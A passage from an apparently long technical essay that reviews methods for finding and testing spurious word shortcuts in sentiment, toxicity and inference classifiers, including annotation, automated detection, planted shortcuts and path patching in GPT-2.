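The alternatives to asking annotators also rely on human judgement. A lexicon contains the judgements of the people who compiled it, and a list of barred pronouns reflects a view about what should matter when classifying a biography. Annotation at least makes the judgement explicit and lets researchers measure disagreement.

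The objections also affect some results much more than others. The confirmed shortcuts for kitchen reviews include the brands Breville, Zojirushi, Corelle and Oxo, which are hard to defend as expressions of sentiment. A few doubtful words would barely change the conclusion for that collection. The filtered list for SST-2 is more sensitive, because it has only 16 confirmed shortcuts among its top 50 words. If "recycled" and "longest" were genuine, the share of confirmed shortcuts would fall from 32% to 28%.

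A better protocol could prevent some of the errors. For each sentence, annotators could say whether replacing the word with another would change the correct label. This would separate the uses of "animated" and make the question about "cannot" clearer. Researchers could publish the split votes to show which words are disputed. They could also ask the same person the same question twice, a check that *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* recommends alongside agreement between annotators. Adding annotators will not make the question clearer if people often contradict themselves.

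### Experts and language models as judges

Some researchers make the judgement themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a classifier for telling ChatGPT's text from text by people. One feature inside a language model separated the two fairly well, scoring 0.82 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers suspected a spurious correlation because punctuation has nothing to do with the content of the texts. They checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

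Their conclusion is sound, but their first reason isn't enough, because the task is to identify who wrote a text and punctuation habits can be real evidence of authorship. The final space is suspicious because it probably reflects how somebody prepared the data and could disappear from the next dataset. Crowd workers who saw only the word or symbol would have had little chance of noticing this. Experts can investigate where a correlation comes from, but we can't measure agreement when only one research team makes the judgments.

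Language models would be cheaper than either. In a side experiment, Qu and colleagues asked BART, a language model from 2019, which sentiment each of 600 words conveys in product reviews. Its ratings correlated at 0.91 with the average answers of five people per word. But they asked what a word suggests to a reader, not whether it is good evidence. A model that matches people's first impressions this closely would also repeat their mistakes about "problems" and "fit". In fact, Qu and colleagues used the model to find words that people would misunderstand.

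More recent work reports similar agreement on other narrow questions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) altered features inside a language model and used a second language model to judge whether each resulting text showed a particular effect. The second model agreed with a human annotator on 92% of 191 texts, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 93%. This is encouraging for tasks where the answer is visible in the text, but spuriousness is harder to judge because it depends on whether the correct label would change if the text were different.

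Ravuru and Srivastava come closer to using a language model as a judge of spuriousness, because a language model proposes their candidate patterns without seeing the labels. They check a second model, Qwen3-32B, against people, but only on whether it assigns the correct label. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 examples from a collection chosen for high disagreement. In a separate audit, 94 of 100 edited texts that it had accepted kept their correct label. Neither figure measures whether people would agree that the proposed patterns are spurious.

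Some evidence suggests that annotators often wouldn't tell the two apart. For sentiment analysis, ten patterns in each of two collections passed the statistical filters, and Ravuru and Srivastava explain them as sentiment words, which express what the task measures. These words may have been included because the request was for patterns that are not logically necessary. "Terrific" is not logically necessary, since a reviewer can praise a film without it. A later test of the classifiers' behaviour ruled these words out as shortcuts.

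For toxic comments, that later test did not identify a similar case. Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, which most people would accept as shortcuts. Another was derogatory language, which most people would probably call direct evidence that a comment is toxic. Pezeshkpour and colleagues exempted hate-lexicon words for that reason. The classifiers did depend on the derogatory language, so testing them could not correct the original judgement that it was a shortcut.

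Researchers could easily compare a current language model with the crowd workers by giving it the same words, sentences and question, and measuring its agreement with them. Neither Ravuru and Srivastava nor Qu and colleagues report such a comparison. The comparison would need to include disputed words such as "recycled" and "cannot", because a model could score well on brand names alone.

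## Can the separation be automated?

Asking annotators about each important word takes time, and developers have to repeat the work for each new dataset. Several research groups have tried to write programs that separate genuine words from shortcuts. Importance scores alone can't do this, so each method adds another kind of evidence, such as similar sentences, a second dataset or simulated eye movements.

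### Matching similar sentences

The direct test of a word is to replace it and see whether the correct label changes. This is impractical for hundreds of words in thousands of sentences, so Wang and Culotta look for existing pairs of similar sentences in which only one contains the word. This technique, called matching, is common in medicine and economics, where researchers who can't run a randomised trial compare each treated person with a similar untreated one. Here the "treatment" is the presence of the word.

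For every sentence s that contains a word w, the program removes w and keeps up to five words on each side. BERT turns this context into a vector. The program then searches the dataset for a sentence s* that lacks w but has a very similar context around some other word. The estimated treatment effect of w is the average difference between the two labels:

τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

N is the number of sentences that contain the word, and a label y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. A pair therefore adds 2 if the sentence with the word is positive and its match is negative, −2 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the labels agree. These are some of the pairs from film reviews.

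| Context with the word | Closest match | Labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's **refreshing** to see a movie that | it's **rare** to see a movie that | 1 and −1 | 2 |
| cast has a lot of **fun** with the material | comedy with a lot of **unfunny** | 1 and −1 | 2 |
| smoothly under the direction of **spielberg** | it works under the direction of **kevin** | 1 and 1 | 0 |

If most pairs for "refreshing" look like the first one, the word has a large positive effect and is probably genuine. If most pairs for "spielberg" look like the last one, swapping the name doesn't change the label, so it is probably a shortcut.

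The examples also show how the estimate can go wrong. Each label applies to a whole sentence, but the program compares only a short part of it. "It's rare to see a movie that" stops before the reviewer says anything good or bad, and the rest of the sentence could have been "moves me this much". The difference of 2 may therefore come from the missing words rather than from "rare". In the Spielberg pair, "smoothly" and "works" express the approval. If the closest match had been "it collapses under the direction of kevin", the difference would have been 2, and the name would have looked genuine.

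Averaging over many pairs would reduce such accidents, but each word has few pairs. The film reviews gave 8,882 matched sentences for 366 words, or about 24 per word. With so few pairs, chance alone would typically shift an estimate by about 0.25.

The estimated effect can also simply reproduce the original correlation, and more pairs would not fix this error. Suppose that 90% of the sentences with "Spielberg" are positive, so their average label is 0.8. The estimated effect is zero only if about 90% of the matches are positive too. If the contexts barely predict the reviewer's opinion, about half of the matches will be positive, because the dataset has equal numbers of both labels. Their average label will be 0, and the estimated effect will be 0.8, the same as the original correlation. Consistent with this concern, the eight words in Wang and Culotta's opening example, four genuine and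 four spurious, have very similar treatment effects.

### A classifier for words

What did differ between those eight words was the quality of the matches. Genuine words tended to have matches with more similar contexts. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier, whose input is a set of numbers about a word and whose output is the probability that the word is spurious. The numbers include

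- the treatment effect, over all pairs and over the five closest
- the treatment effect with more weight on closer matches
- the average, maximum and spread of the similarity scores
- the similarity of the closest positive sentence and of the closest negative one
- the word's coefficient in the original sentiment or toxicity classifier
- several measures of how the matched contexts differ.

Weighting can change an estimate considerably. Suppose a word has three matches, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and label differences of 0, 0 and 2. The plain average of the differences is about 0.67, but the weighted average is 0.8 / 2.1, or about 0.38.

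On film reviews, the word classifier's coefficients were 1.3 for the average similarity of the matches and 0.8 for the treatment effect. The inputs were on a common scale, so closeness of match had more weight than the effect that matching was meant to measure. Wang and Culotta conclude that close matches are good evidence that a word is genuine. One possible reason is that reviewers use opinion words in stock phrases, such as "it's refreshing to see", where another adjective fits easily, while a director's name tends to appear with details of one film. If so, match quality is correlated with genuineness but does not make a word genuine, and the word classifier has itself learned a shortcut. It would then fail on genuine words in unusual contexts. Wang and Culotta did find that many errors involved genuine words too infrequent to have good matches.

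They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random spurious word a higher spuriousness score than a random genuine word. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the "same collection" column below, they trained on nine tenths of the labelled words, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every word had been in a test set. For the last column, they trained on the other collection for the same task.

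| Collection | Labelled words | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

An AUC of 0.657 means that, given one genuine and one spurious word, the classifier ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. This is still well above guessing, and the test is hard because all the words correlate strongly with a label. Some spurious words appear in 20 positive texts and only a few negative ones.

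Wang and Culotta say that 200 to 300 labelled words are enough, and the two toxicity collections had even fewer. But with so few words, each score is uncertain by roughly ±0.06 to 0.10, so the apparent gains from transfer on Kindle reviews and tweets may be chance. The tweet figures also conflict with the paper's text, which reports that transfer made the score 6% worse. The two numbers may have been swapped in the table. Either way, the largest clear loss is on Wikipedia comments, where the AUC fell by almost 0.10.

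The results for individual words are also mixed. A classifier trained on Kindle words correctly gave "spielberg", "cinema" and "culture" high spuriousness scores in film reviews, but it disagreed with the annotators about "unique" and "ages". In Wikipedia comments, the word classifier put "parasites" among the most spurious words, although the annotators had labelled it genuine. In Kindle reviews, it put "returned" and "halfway" among the most genuine words, which makes sense because readers return books they dislike or give up halfway.

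The training labels come from two annotators, who decided which words were spurious. The AUC measures how well the classifier reproduces their decisions. If the annotators were wrong about a type of word, the classifier would learn the mistake, and repeating it would raise the AUC. The method therefore saves work on new words and collections, but someone still has to decide what counts as evidence for the task.

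### Comparing two collections

Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid labelled words altogether. They start with the attention-based ranking of important words, then compare each word's importance in two collections for the same task. "Good" and "terrible" should matter in any set of reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

The raw scores may have different ranges in the two collections, so the program first rescales each set to run from 0 to 1:

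Ĩ(t) = (I(t) − min) / (max − min)

I(t) is the importance of word t, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in that collection. It then subtracts the rescaled score in collection B from the one in collection A:

D(t) = Ĩ_A(t) − Ĩ_B(t)

Words with the largest D top the list of suspected shortcuts for A. Reversing the subtraction gives the list for B. Wang and colleagues describe this as finding words whose ranks differ, but the formula compares scores. Here is an example with made-up scores.

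| Word | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | D for films | D for restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Spielberg | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| ambitious | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| delicious | 0.35 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

"Great" drops out of both lists, as it should. But "delicious" now looks like the worst shortcut in the restaurant reviews, and "ambitious" scores almost the same as "Spielberg" in the film reviews. Both words are legitimate evidence that happens to suit one subject. D measures how specific an important word is to one collection, and directors' names and praise for food are both specific in this way.

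The penalty for rare words adds to the problem. "Delicious" is uncommon in film reviews, so its score there would be low even if the model responded to it strongly. If a word never occurs in the second collection, the published penalty divides by log 1, which is zero, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handle this. Frequency is also an unreliable guide. Wang and colleagues push rare words down their list, while Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, treat rare words strongly linked to a label as spurious.

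### Replacing words with synonyms

The last step is meant to identify words like "delicious" that were wrongly suspected of being shortcuts. For each suspected shortcut, the program collects up to N substitutes from three sources: word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, WordNet (a database of word meanings) and DBpedia (a database of facts from Wikipedia). In the vector search, a substitute must have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original word. In every sentence that contains the original word, the program tries each substitute in turn and compares the model's accuracy before and after.

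Wang and colleagues expect a model that has learned what "delicious" means to do equally well when "tasty" replaces it. If accuracy drops by less than a chosen limit, say from 95% to 94%, they remove "delicious" from the list of suspected shortcuts. A model that has only memorised a link between "Pyrex" and positive reviews may do worse when another word for glassware replaces it. "Pyrex" stays on the list if the drop exceeds the limit, for example if accuracy falls to 85%.

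The table shows shortcut precision in the top 50 words after each step.

| Collection | Importance ranking | After comparing collections | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, comparing film sentences with Yelp reviews raised the number of shortcuts in the top 50 from one to two. The gain was probably so small because critics praise films with words that restaurant customers seldom use, such as "thought-provoking" and "exhilarating". Replacing synonyms then raised the number to 16. On Yelp, the same two steps raised the number from 9 to 15 and then to 28.

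Wang and colleagues compared kitchen reviews with electronics reviews, both from Amazon. This comparison alone reached a precision of 1.00 in the top 50, so the synonym step had nothing to improve there. Customers probably praise saucepans and headphones in much the same words, so subtraction removes the shared opinion words and leaves "Cuisinart" and "utensils". The choice of second collection therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the best one shares the vocabulary of opinion but not the subject.

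Precision does not measure how many shortcuts a method misses. If the kitchen model uses "Bought" and "Arrived" as shortcuts, the comparison will probably mistake them for genuine evidence and discard them, because they are likely to matter just as much in electronics reviews.

### Shortcuts that two datasets share

Ravuru and Srivastava make this objection more generally. Comparing collections can expose a shortcut only if at least one collection lacks it, and they argue that this is rare when the collections share the annotation procedure that produced the bias. In MNLI, for example, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain "never" as for other pairs. SNLI has a similar excess of negation because its crowd workers also had to write contradictions. Negation would therefore be important in both datasets, and someone comparing them would mistake it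 for genuine evidence.

The objection is weaker for product reviews, since customers don't follow a common set of instructions when they write them. But people can share habits without instructions. If users harass the same ethnic groups on Wikipedia and on Twitter, the names of those groups will correlate with toxicity in both places, and comparing the two sites will miss the shortcuts that do the most harm.

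Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline doesn't use a second dataset, but its automatic filters also depend on a rule of thumb. The filters test whether each pattern's link to a label holds in a separate part of the data, and can then drop a pattern as "definitional" if it occurs in too large a share of the texts with that label. A single opinion word such as "terrific" will usually pass this last filter, because most positive reviews don't contain it.

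### Substitutes that are not synonyms

The synonym step assumes that the substitute leaves the meaning unchanged, but one of Wang and colleagues' two printed examples breaks this assumption. A customer praises an iPhone remote-control app, and the program replaces "iPhone" with "ipod", a different product, which turns the prediction from positive to negative. This still looks like a mistake by the model, because neither product name expresses an opinion. However, a loose substitute for an opinion word can change the correct label. "Cheap" often means badly made, while "inexpensive" is usually a compliment. If the program swapped one for the other, accuracy would fall and a genuine word would stay on the list of shortcuts.

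In the other example, the program replaces "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a bread box, and the prediction changes from negative to positive. The substitute is closer in meaning, but the result, "keep loaf I made fresh", is not good English, and the odd phrasing could explain part of the change. A large drop in accuracy can therefore have at least three causes: a shortcut, a change in meaning or an awkward sentence.

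A small drop in accuracy is ambiguous too. If a review says "Spielberg's film is a masterpiece", the model can get the label right without the name, so replacing the name will hardly affect accuracy. If the substitute is another admired director, the model may use the new name as a shortcut instead. In both cases "Spielberg" would come off the list.

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that supports the same point. A BERT classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review negative. LIME, which estimates importance by deleting random sets of words and measuring how the output changes, gave high scores to "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Tung and colleagues replaced these and other words with synonyms from WordNet, and the prediction stayed the same, so the synonym step would not classify any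 of them as a shortcut.

Yet removing some of the same words made the model label the review positive, although it still contained "too slow" and "give up". Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a favourable review made the model label it negative, although the meaning hadn't changed. Tung and colleagues conclude that a model can be stable under substitution without relying on sensible words, and vice versa. This is one chosen review, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Dictionary substitution can also distort a sentence, as one of the WordNet substitutes for "slow" was "obtuse".

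Their alternative, TOKI, checks whether the words that contributed most to a correct prediction are related in meaning to the name of the predicted class. They compared its results with human judgements on about 8,000 predictions and report accuracy 142% higher than a baseline that used only the model's confidence. That baseline was weak, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and the baseline can therefore have been right at most about 41% of the time.

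A word can also be related to a class without being evidence for it. Tung and colleagues count opposites such as "hot" and "cold" as related, so "excellent" might count as related to "negative". "Problems" is related to "negative" too, but satisfied customers often use it. Here the human judgement lies partly in the name of the class, and a name like "positive" gives little indication of which words should matter in a review of a bread box.

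### Words that change their neighbours

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's vector for each word before and after fine-tuning. Developers usually start from a general language model such as RoBERTa and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled texts. Words with similar vectors are neighbours, and a word's neighbours give a rough picture of how the model represents it.

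They introduce the idea with a hypothetical example. A classifier might link "performances" to praise because critics so often write "excellent performances". After fine-tuning, the vector for this neutral word would lie close to the vectors for words of praise. For the experiment, they filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. They also report results for "spielberg" in SST-2, where 92% of the sentences containing the name are positive without any filtering.

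| Word | Some neighbours before fine-tuning | Some neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | cook, store, library | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| spielberg | spiegel, rosenberg, iceberg | exquisite, important, remarkable |

To turn such changes into a number, Chew and colleagues take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and the 100 nearest afterwards. A reference model gives each neighbour a probability of being positive (or toxic, for comments). The spurious score is the average absolute difference between corresponding neighbours:

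score = (1/100) Σ |f(nᵢ before) − f(nᵢ after)|

For instance, if the closest neighbour changes from one with a probability of 0.60 to one with 0.05, that pair contributes 0.55. "Movie" scored 67.4 out of 100 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered ones. "Film", which the researchers had not linked to either label, scored 0.03 both times. The score clearly detects a strong correlation that researchers have planted.

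Real datasets are harder because the reference model in the experiment was trained on unbiased data, which a developer looking for unknown shortcuts doesn't have. Chew and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned model itself to assess the neighbours, so any shortcuts it has learned can distort the score. Three annotators then checked the highest-scoring words.

| Method, on SST-2 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
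|---|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, all three steps | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Chew and colleagues call the precision similar and stress that their method needs only one dataset. They are right to be cautious about the comparison, because the two teams used different language models and asked annotators different questions. The share of 0.53 also can't be an exact count of majority votes, since it would mean 26.5 words out of 50. On Chew and colleagues' other two collections, the top-50 figures were 0.40 for Amazon reviews and 0.43 for online comments.

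Another reason for caution is that the confirmed shortcuts include "not" and "problem" for SST-2, and "average" and "flashy" for Amazon reviews. A customer who calls a product average is expressing an opinion, and "not" is often necessary to determine a label. The method has trouble with such words because it treats any drift towards praise or blame as a loss of meaning, but good training should sometimes produce that drift. In Kindle reviews, for example, the vector for "typo" should move towards those of other complaints. This is a form of the same problem as with "delicious".

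Chew and colleagues also assume that the general language model was free of the shortcut before fine-tuning, since it hadn't been trained on the task's labels. They acknowledge that their method can't address biases from the model's original training texts. "Racist" was among the neighbours of "black" even before fine-tuning, so a model may start with an association that the score can't fully capture, because it measures change.

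### Comparing attention with reading times

HuaSLIM takes its evidence from how people read. Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, reason that a shortcut should get more attention from a model than from a human reader. They calculate how strongly each word is associated with a label, once with the model's attention scores as weights and once with human attention, and rescale both results to run from 0 to 1. A word's shortcut degree is

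(model score − human score) / model score.

If the model score is 0.80 and the human score is 0.20, the degree is 0.75. If the two scores are equal, the degree is zero.

Recording people's eye movements is expensive, however, so Ren and Xiong instead used E-Z Reader, a program that simulates how long a reader's eyes rest on each word. This makes the central assumption doubtful, because reading times depend heavily on how common and predictable a word is, and people look longer at words they find difficult. An unfamiliar surname might hold a reader's gaze longer than "good", and so look like better evidence of a film's quality.

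The printed results for MNLI show how little the human side contributes. These are the scores for four items associated with the contradiction label.

| Item | Model attention | Simulated human attention | Final shortcut degree, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| not | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| full stop | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| never | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The simulated scores are only about 4% to 6% lower than the model's, and these gaps determine the final order. Putting the full stop first is sensible, because it can't make one sentence contradict another. But "no", "not" and "never" remain near the top, even though a correct prediction often depends on them.

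Ren and Xiong tested the list by masking the top 5% of words, retraining BERT and measuring its accuracy on five difficult test sets. Accuracy was 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points higher than when they chose words by the same attention-based association without comparing it with human reading times. This suggests that the comparison helps, though annotators didn't check the words, and the tests covered inference, fact-checking and paraphrase rather than sentiment. The method relies on human judgement in choosing reading time as a stand-in for relevance.

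### Defining a shortcut by failure

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) try to avoid the subjective question of whether a word expresses an opinion. They use Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, something that works on data like the training data but fails on other data. They also object to Wang and colleagues exempting words that are useful across datasets, because a word like "good" can mislead a model in "not good".

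The program masks a text's words one at a time, starting with the least important as ranked by integrated gradients, until the prediction changes. The words still unmasked just before the change form a trigger. For example, a complaint might shrink to "don't like", which gives the pattern "don't like" → negative. A trigger can contain several words, so the method can find combinations that a list of single words would miss.

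A pattern counts as a shortcut if it passes three tests.

1. On the other data, the model gives the pattern's label to more than 50% of the texts that contain the trigger.
2. On the familiar data, more than 70% of the model's predictions of that label for texts with the trigger are correct.
3. On the other data, the model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) is more than 5 points lower for texts with the trigger than for all texts.

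Haraguchi and colleagues applied this to a RoBERTa model trained to label tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and used Amazon reviews as the other data. The model's F1 score on all the Amazon reviews was 60.3.

| Pattern | Amazon texts with the trigger that get this label | Correct on tweets | Change in F1 on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst" → negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Perfect" → positive | 96.0% | 88.6% | −12.9 |
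| "poor" → negative | 87.1% | 76.0% | −12.9 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

Almost every shortcut the method found for sentiment contained an opinion word. "Excellent" was also one of the top words in Wang and colleagues' Yelp ranking. Although both procedures use a second dataset, comparing importance across collections tends to classify such a word as legitimate, because it matters in all of them, while comparing performance classifies it as a shortcut.

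Haraguchi and colleagues attribute the failures to neutral Amazon reviews, which often mix praise and complaint. They suspect that the model picks one opinion word and ignores the others. That would be a real fault that a search for irrelevant words would never find. But "neutral" may also mean something different in the Amazon data. A neutral tweet may express no opinion, while a neutral Amazon review often has opinions on both sides. A model that learned the first meaning will fail on the second even if it interprets every word correctly.

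A low F1 score also does not prove that the trigger caused the errors, since reviews containing "worst" may be harder to classify for other reasons. If masking never changes the prediction, the program reports the last remaining word as the trigger, whether or not the model depends on it. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not yet have a way to validate the shortcuts they find.

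On inference data, the method recovered the known link between negation and contradiction. It also found patterns that Haraguchi and colleagues describe as previously unknown, such as "soon" in the second sentence signaling the neutral label. Here the other data came from ANLI, a dataset designed to be difficult for models.

No annotator has to judge the words, but people still choose the second dataset, decide that its labels mean the same thing, and set the three thresholds. If the limit were 10 points instead of 5, "Excellent" would no longer be a shortcut. "Spielberg" → positive would probably fail if the second dataset were news articles, because news about him can be good or bad, but it might pass with next year's film reviews if his next film is a success.

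## Does the model really depend on the shortcut?

People can decide without running a model whether "Spielberg" helps determine a review's sentiment, but finding out whether a particular classifier depends on the name takes an experiment. The obvious experiment is to change the text and see whether the prediction changes. What the result means depends on whether the change also affects the correct label.

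Deleting a word shows whether it affects the prediction. A label-preserving edit removes a word or a wider pattern without changing the correct label, so it shows whether the model depends on that wording to reach the same answer.

| Edit to "a terrific film by Spielberg" | Correct label afterwards | What a changed prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "terrific" | Unclear | The model uses the word, as it should |
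| Replace "terrific" with "wonderful" | Positive | The model needs that particular word |
| Replace "Spielberg" with "Smith" | Positive | The model depends on the name |

A model is right to become unsure when deletion leaves only "a film by Spielberg", because the text has lost its only praise. But if a model becomes unsure about "a wonderful film by Spielberg", it has learned too little about how people express praise. Deleting words can't distinguish these two models on its own. This matters little when testing a director's name, because deleting the name doesn't change the correct label.

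### Planted shortcuts

With ordinary data, nobody knows in advance which words a classifier depends on, so there is no known answer to check an importance list against. Bastings and colleagues created a known answer by planting shortcuts in the training data. They added nonsense words to the model's vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and labeled each copy according to the nonsense words in it. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

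Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. With a single-word shortcut, one nonsense word always means a positive label and another always means a negative one. With a context shortcut, these words determine the label only if a third nonsense word is also present. With an ordered pair, the label depends on which of two words comes first. In their example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets a negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If the text contains only "zeroa", it keeps its original positive label.

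The researchers confirmed with two checks that the models had learned these rules. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The planted words lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers therefore knew which words the model depended on before they looked at any importance scores.

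They then measured how many of the planted words each importance method ranked at the top. For a two-word shortcut, precision is the share of the top two words that are planted. The table shows SST-2 results for some of the better settings of each method. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

| Importance method | BERT, single word | BERT, context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered pair |
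|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length is the simplest of these methods. It measures the slope of the model's output with respect to each number in a token's vector, then takes the length of the vector formed by these slopes. It works almost perfectly for BERT, even though a slope at the real input can miss a feature entirely, as Sundararajan and colleagues' example with a flat output shows. For the LSTM, it usually finds only one word of a two-word shortcut.

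Small choices within a method also matter. Averaging the slopes instead of taking their length lets positive and negative slopes cancel, and precision for BERT on SST-2 then falls to between 0.41 and 0.45. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the average in an earlier experiment and found planted single words only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging. In one film-review sentence, gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Comparing these results would have done very little to help a developer decide whether the classifier relied on Clint Eastwood's name.

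These results favour gradient length for BERT, but they come from one training run per setting. The planted words were also unusually easy to identify, because each rule was always right and nothing else in the altered texts predicted the label. In real reviews, words like "terrific" also predict the label and should often rank above "Spielberg". The experiment also leaves out attention scores, so it doesn't test the ranking that Wang and colleagues used.

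### Tracing an actor's name through the model

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted more realistic shortcuts. They kept a two-sentence passage from each IMDB review and replaced some actors' names. In one version of the training data, Morgan Freeman was linked to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. They chose the names arbitrarily.

They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer "A" for negative reviews and "B" for positive ones. They then tested it on about 10,000 reviews in three versions: one with the original actor, one with the actor linked to praise and one with the actor linked to complaints. Changing the actor doesn't change a review's correct label, so a change in accuracy shows how much the model depends on the name.

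When the planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews (about 72), replacing the original actor with a planted name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews given the actor linked to complaints, and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative reviews given the actor linked to praise. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly classified between 1% and 7% of the negative reviews that contained the favourable name.

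With names in 0.1% of the training reviews, accuracy still dropped by 4 points when only 80% of an actor's reviews had the expected label. A real director or actor could easily have reviews that skewed, so this result is better evidence about names like "Spielberg" than results from a nonsense word that always matches the label.

Eshuijs and colleagues then used a technique called path patching, which takes three runs, to look for the parts of the model that carried the effect.

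1. Run the model on a review with the planted name, and record the gap between its scores for "A" and "B".
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and save the output of every component.
3. Run the original review again, but substitute one saved output at a time, and measure how much the gap changes.

If substituting a component's output closes much of the gap, that component helps carry the name's influence. In the model Eshuijs and colleagues studied most closely, substituting the output of one attention head in layer 11 had the strongest effect, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller effects. These heads draw on the name and push the answer towards a label. Substituting the outputs that feed into them showed that they depend mainly on the feed-forward block in the first layer, which processes each position separately. The researchers infer that this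 block adds information about the person, which the later heads turn into evidence for "A" or "B".

To measure how much of the effect travels along this route, the researchers took reviews containing a random name and, along the route only, swapped in the signals from runs with the planted name. On positive reviews, the name linked to complaints had lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the route alone lowered it by 11.0. On negative reviews, the same name had raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the route alone raised it by 11.4. The route therefore explains about 56% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

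Disabling the heads gives a more practical test. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Correct label | Actor in the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Linked to complaints | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Linked to praise | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with the original actor barely changed. The heads thus strongly affect how the model handles the planted names but have little effect on the rest of the task. Most of the remaining drop is on negative reviews, where the favourable name still lowers accuracy by about 11 points.

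This is stronger evidence of dependence than any importance score, because the errors disappeared when the researchers changed the computation. Path patching is harder to apply to shortcuts that nobody planted, because it requires a suspected word from the start. When the planted names were rarer, more components took part, and the most important head no longer responded differently to the planted name than to a random one.

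Eshuijs and colleagues also used their findings to build a method that scores each token's importance without needing a suspected shortcut to test. For each influential head, it multiplies the attention on a token by the evidence for a label that the head would copy from that token, then adds up the results. It ranked planted names above random ones about as well as LIME did, but left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to set a cut-off.

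On reviews without planted names, however, it also gave high scores to "good" and "bless". Across the reviews they checked, it placed as many sentiment words in the top five as LIME (29 each). In a complaint that blamed the director for a "terrible flick", its top word was "director", while LIME's was "terrible". The researchers describe a shortcut as a decision the model makes before processing the whole text. But a model may also decide early because of a word like "good", so an early decision alone doesn't show whether the word is a shortcut or genuine evidence.

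### Testing unknown patterns with UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK for cases where nobody knows the shortcut in advance. It searches for patterns that correlate with a label, then tests whether a model depends on them by making edits that preserve the label. For natural language inference, they started with 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each a premise followed by a hypothesis, divided equally among the three labels.

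**Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o receives 40 unlabelled examples at a time and suggests up to five patterns that are not essential to the task. It writes each pattern as a Python rule. For example, one rule returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Because each rule is code, it gives the same answer every time and later steps can reuse it. On MNLI, this step produced 625 candidate patterns.

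**Cleaning the list.** Qwen3-32B, which comes from a different company than GPT-4o, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that don't. The program also merges near-duplicates, leaving 172 patterns.

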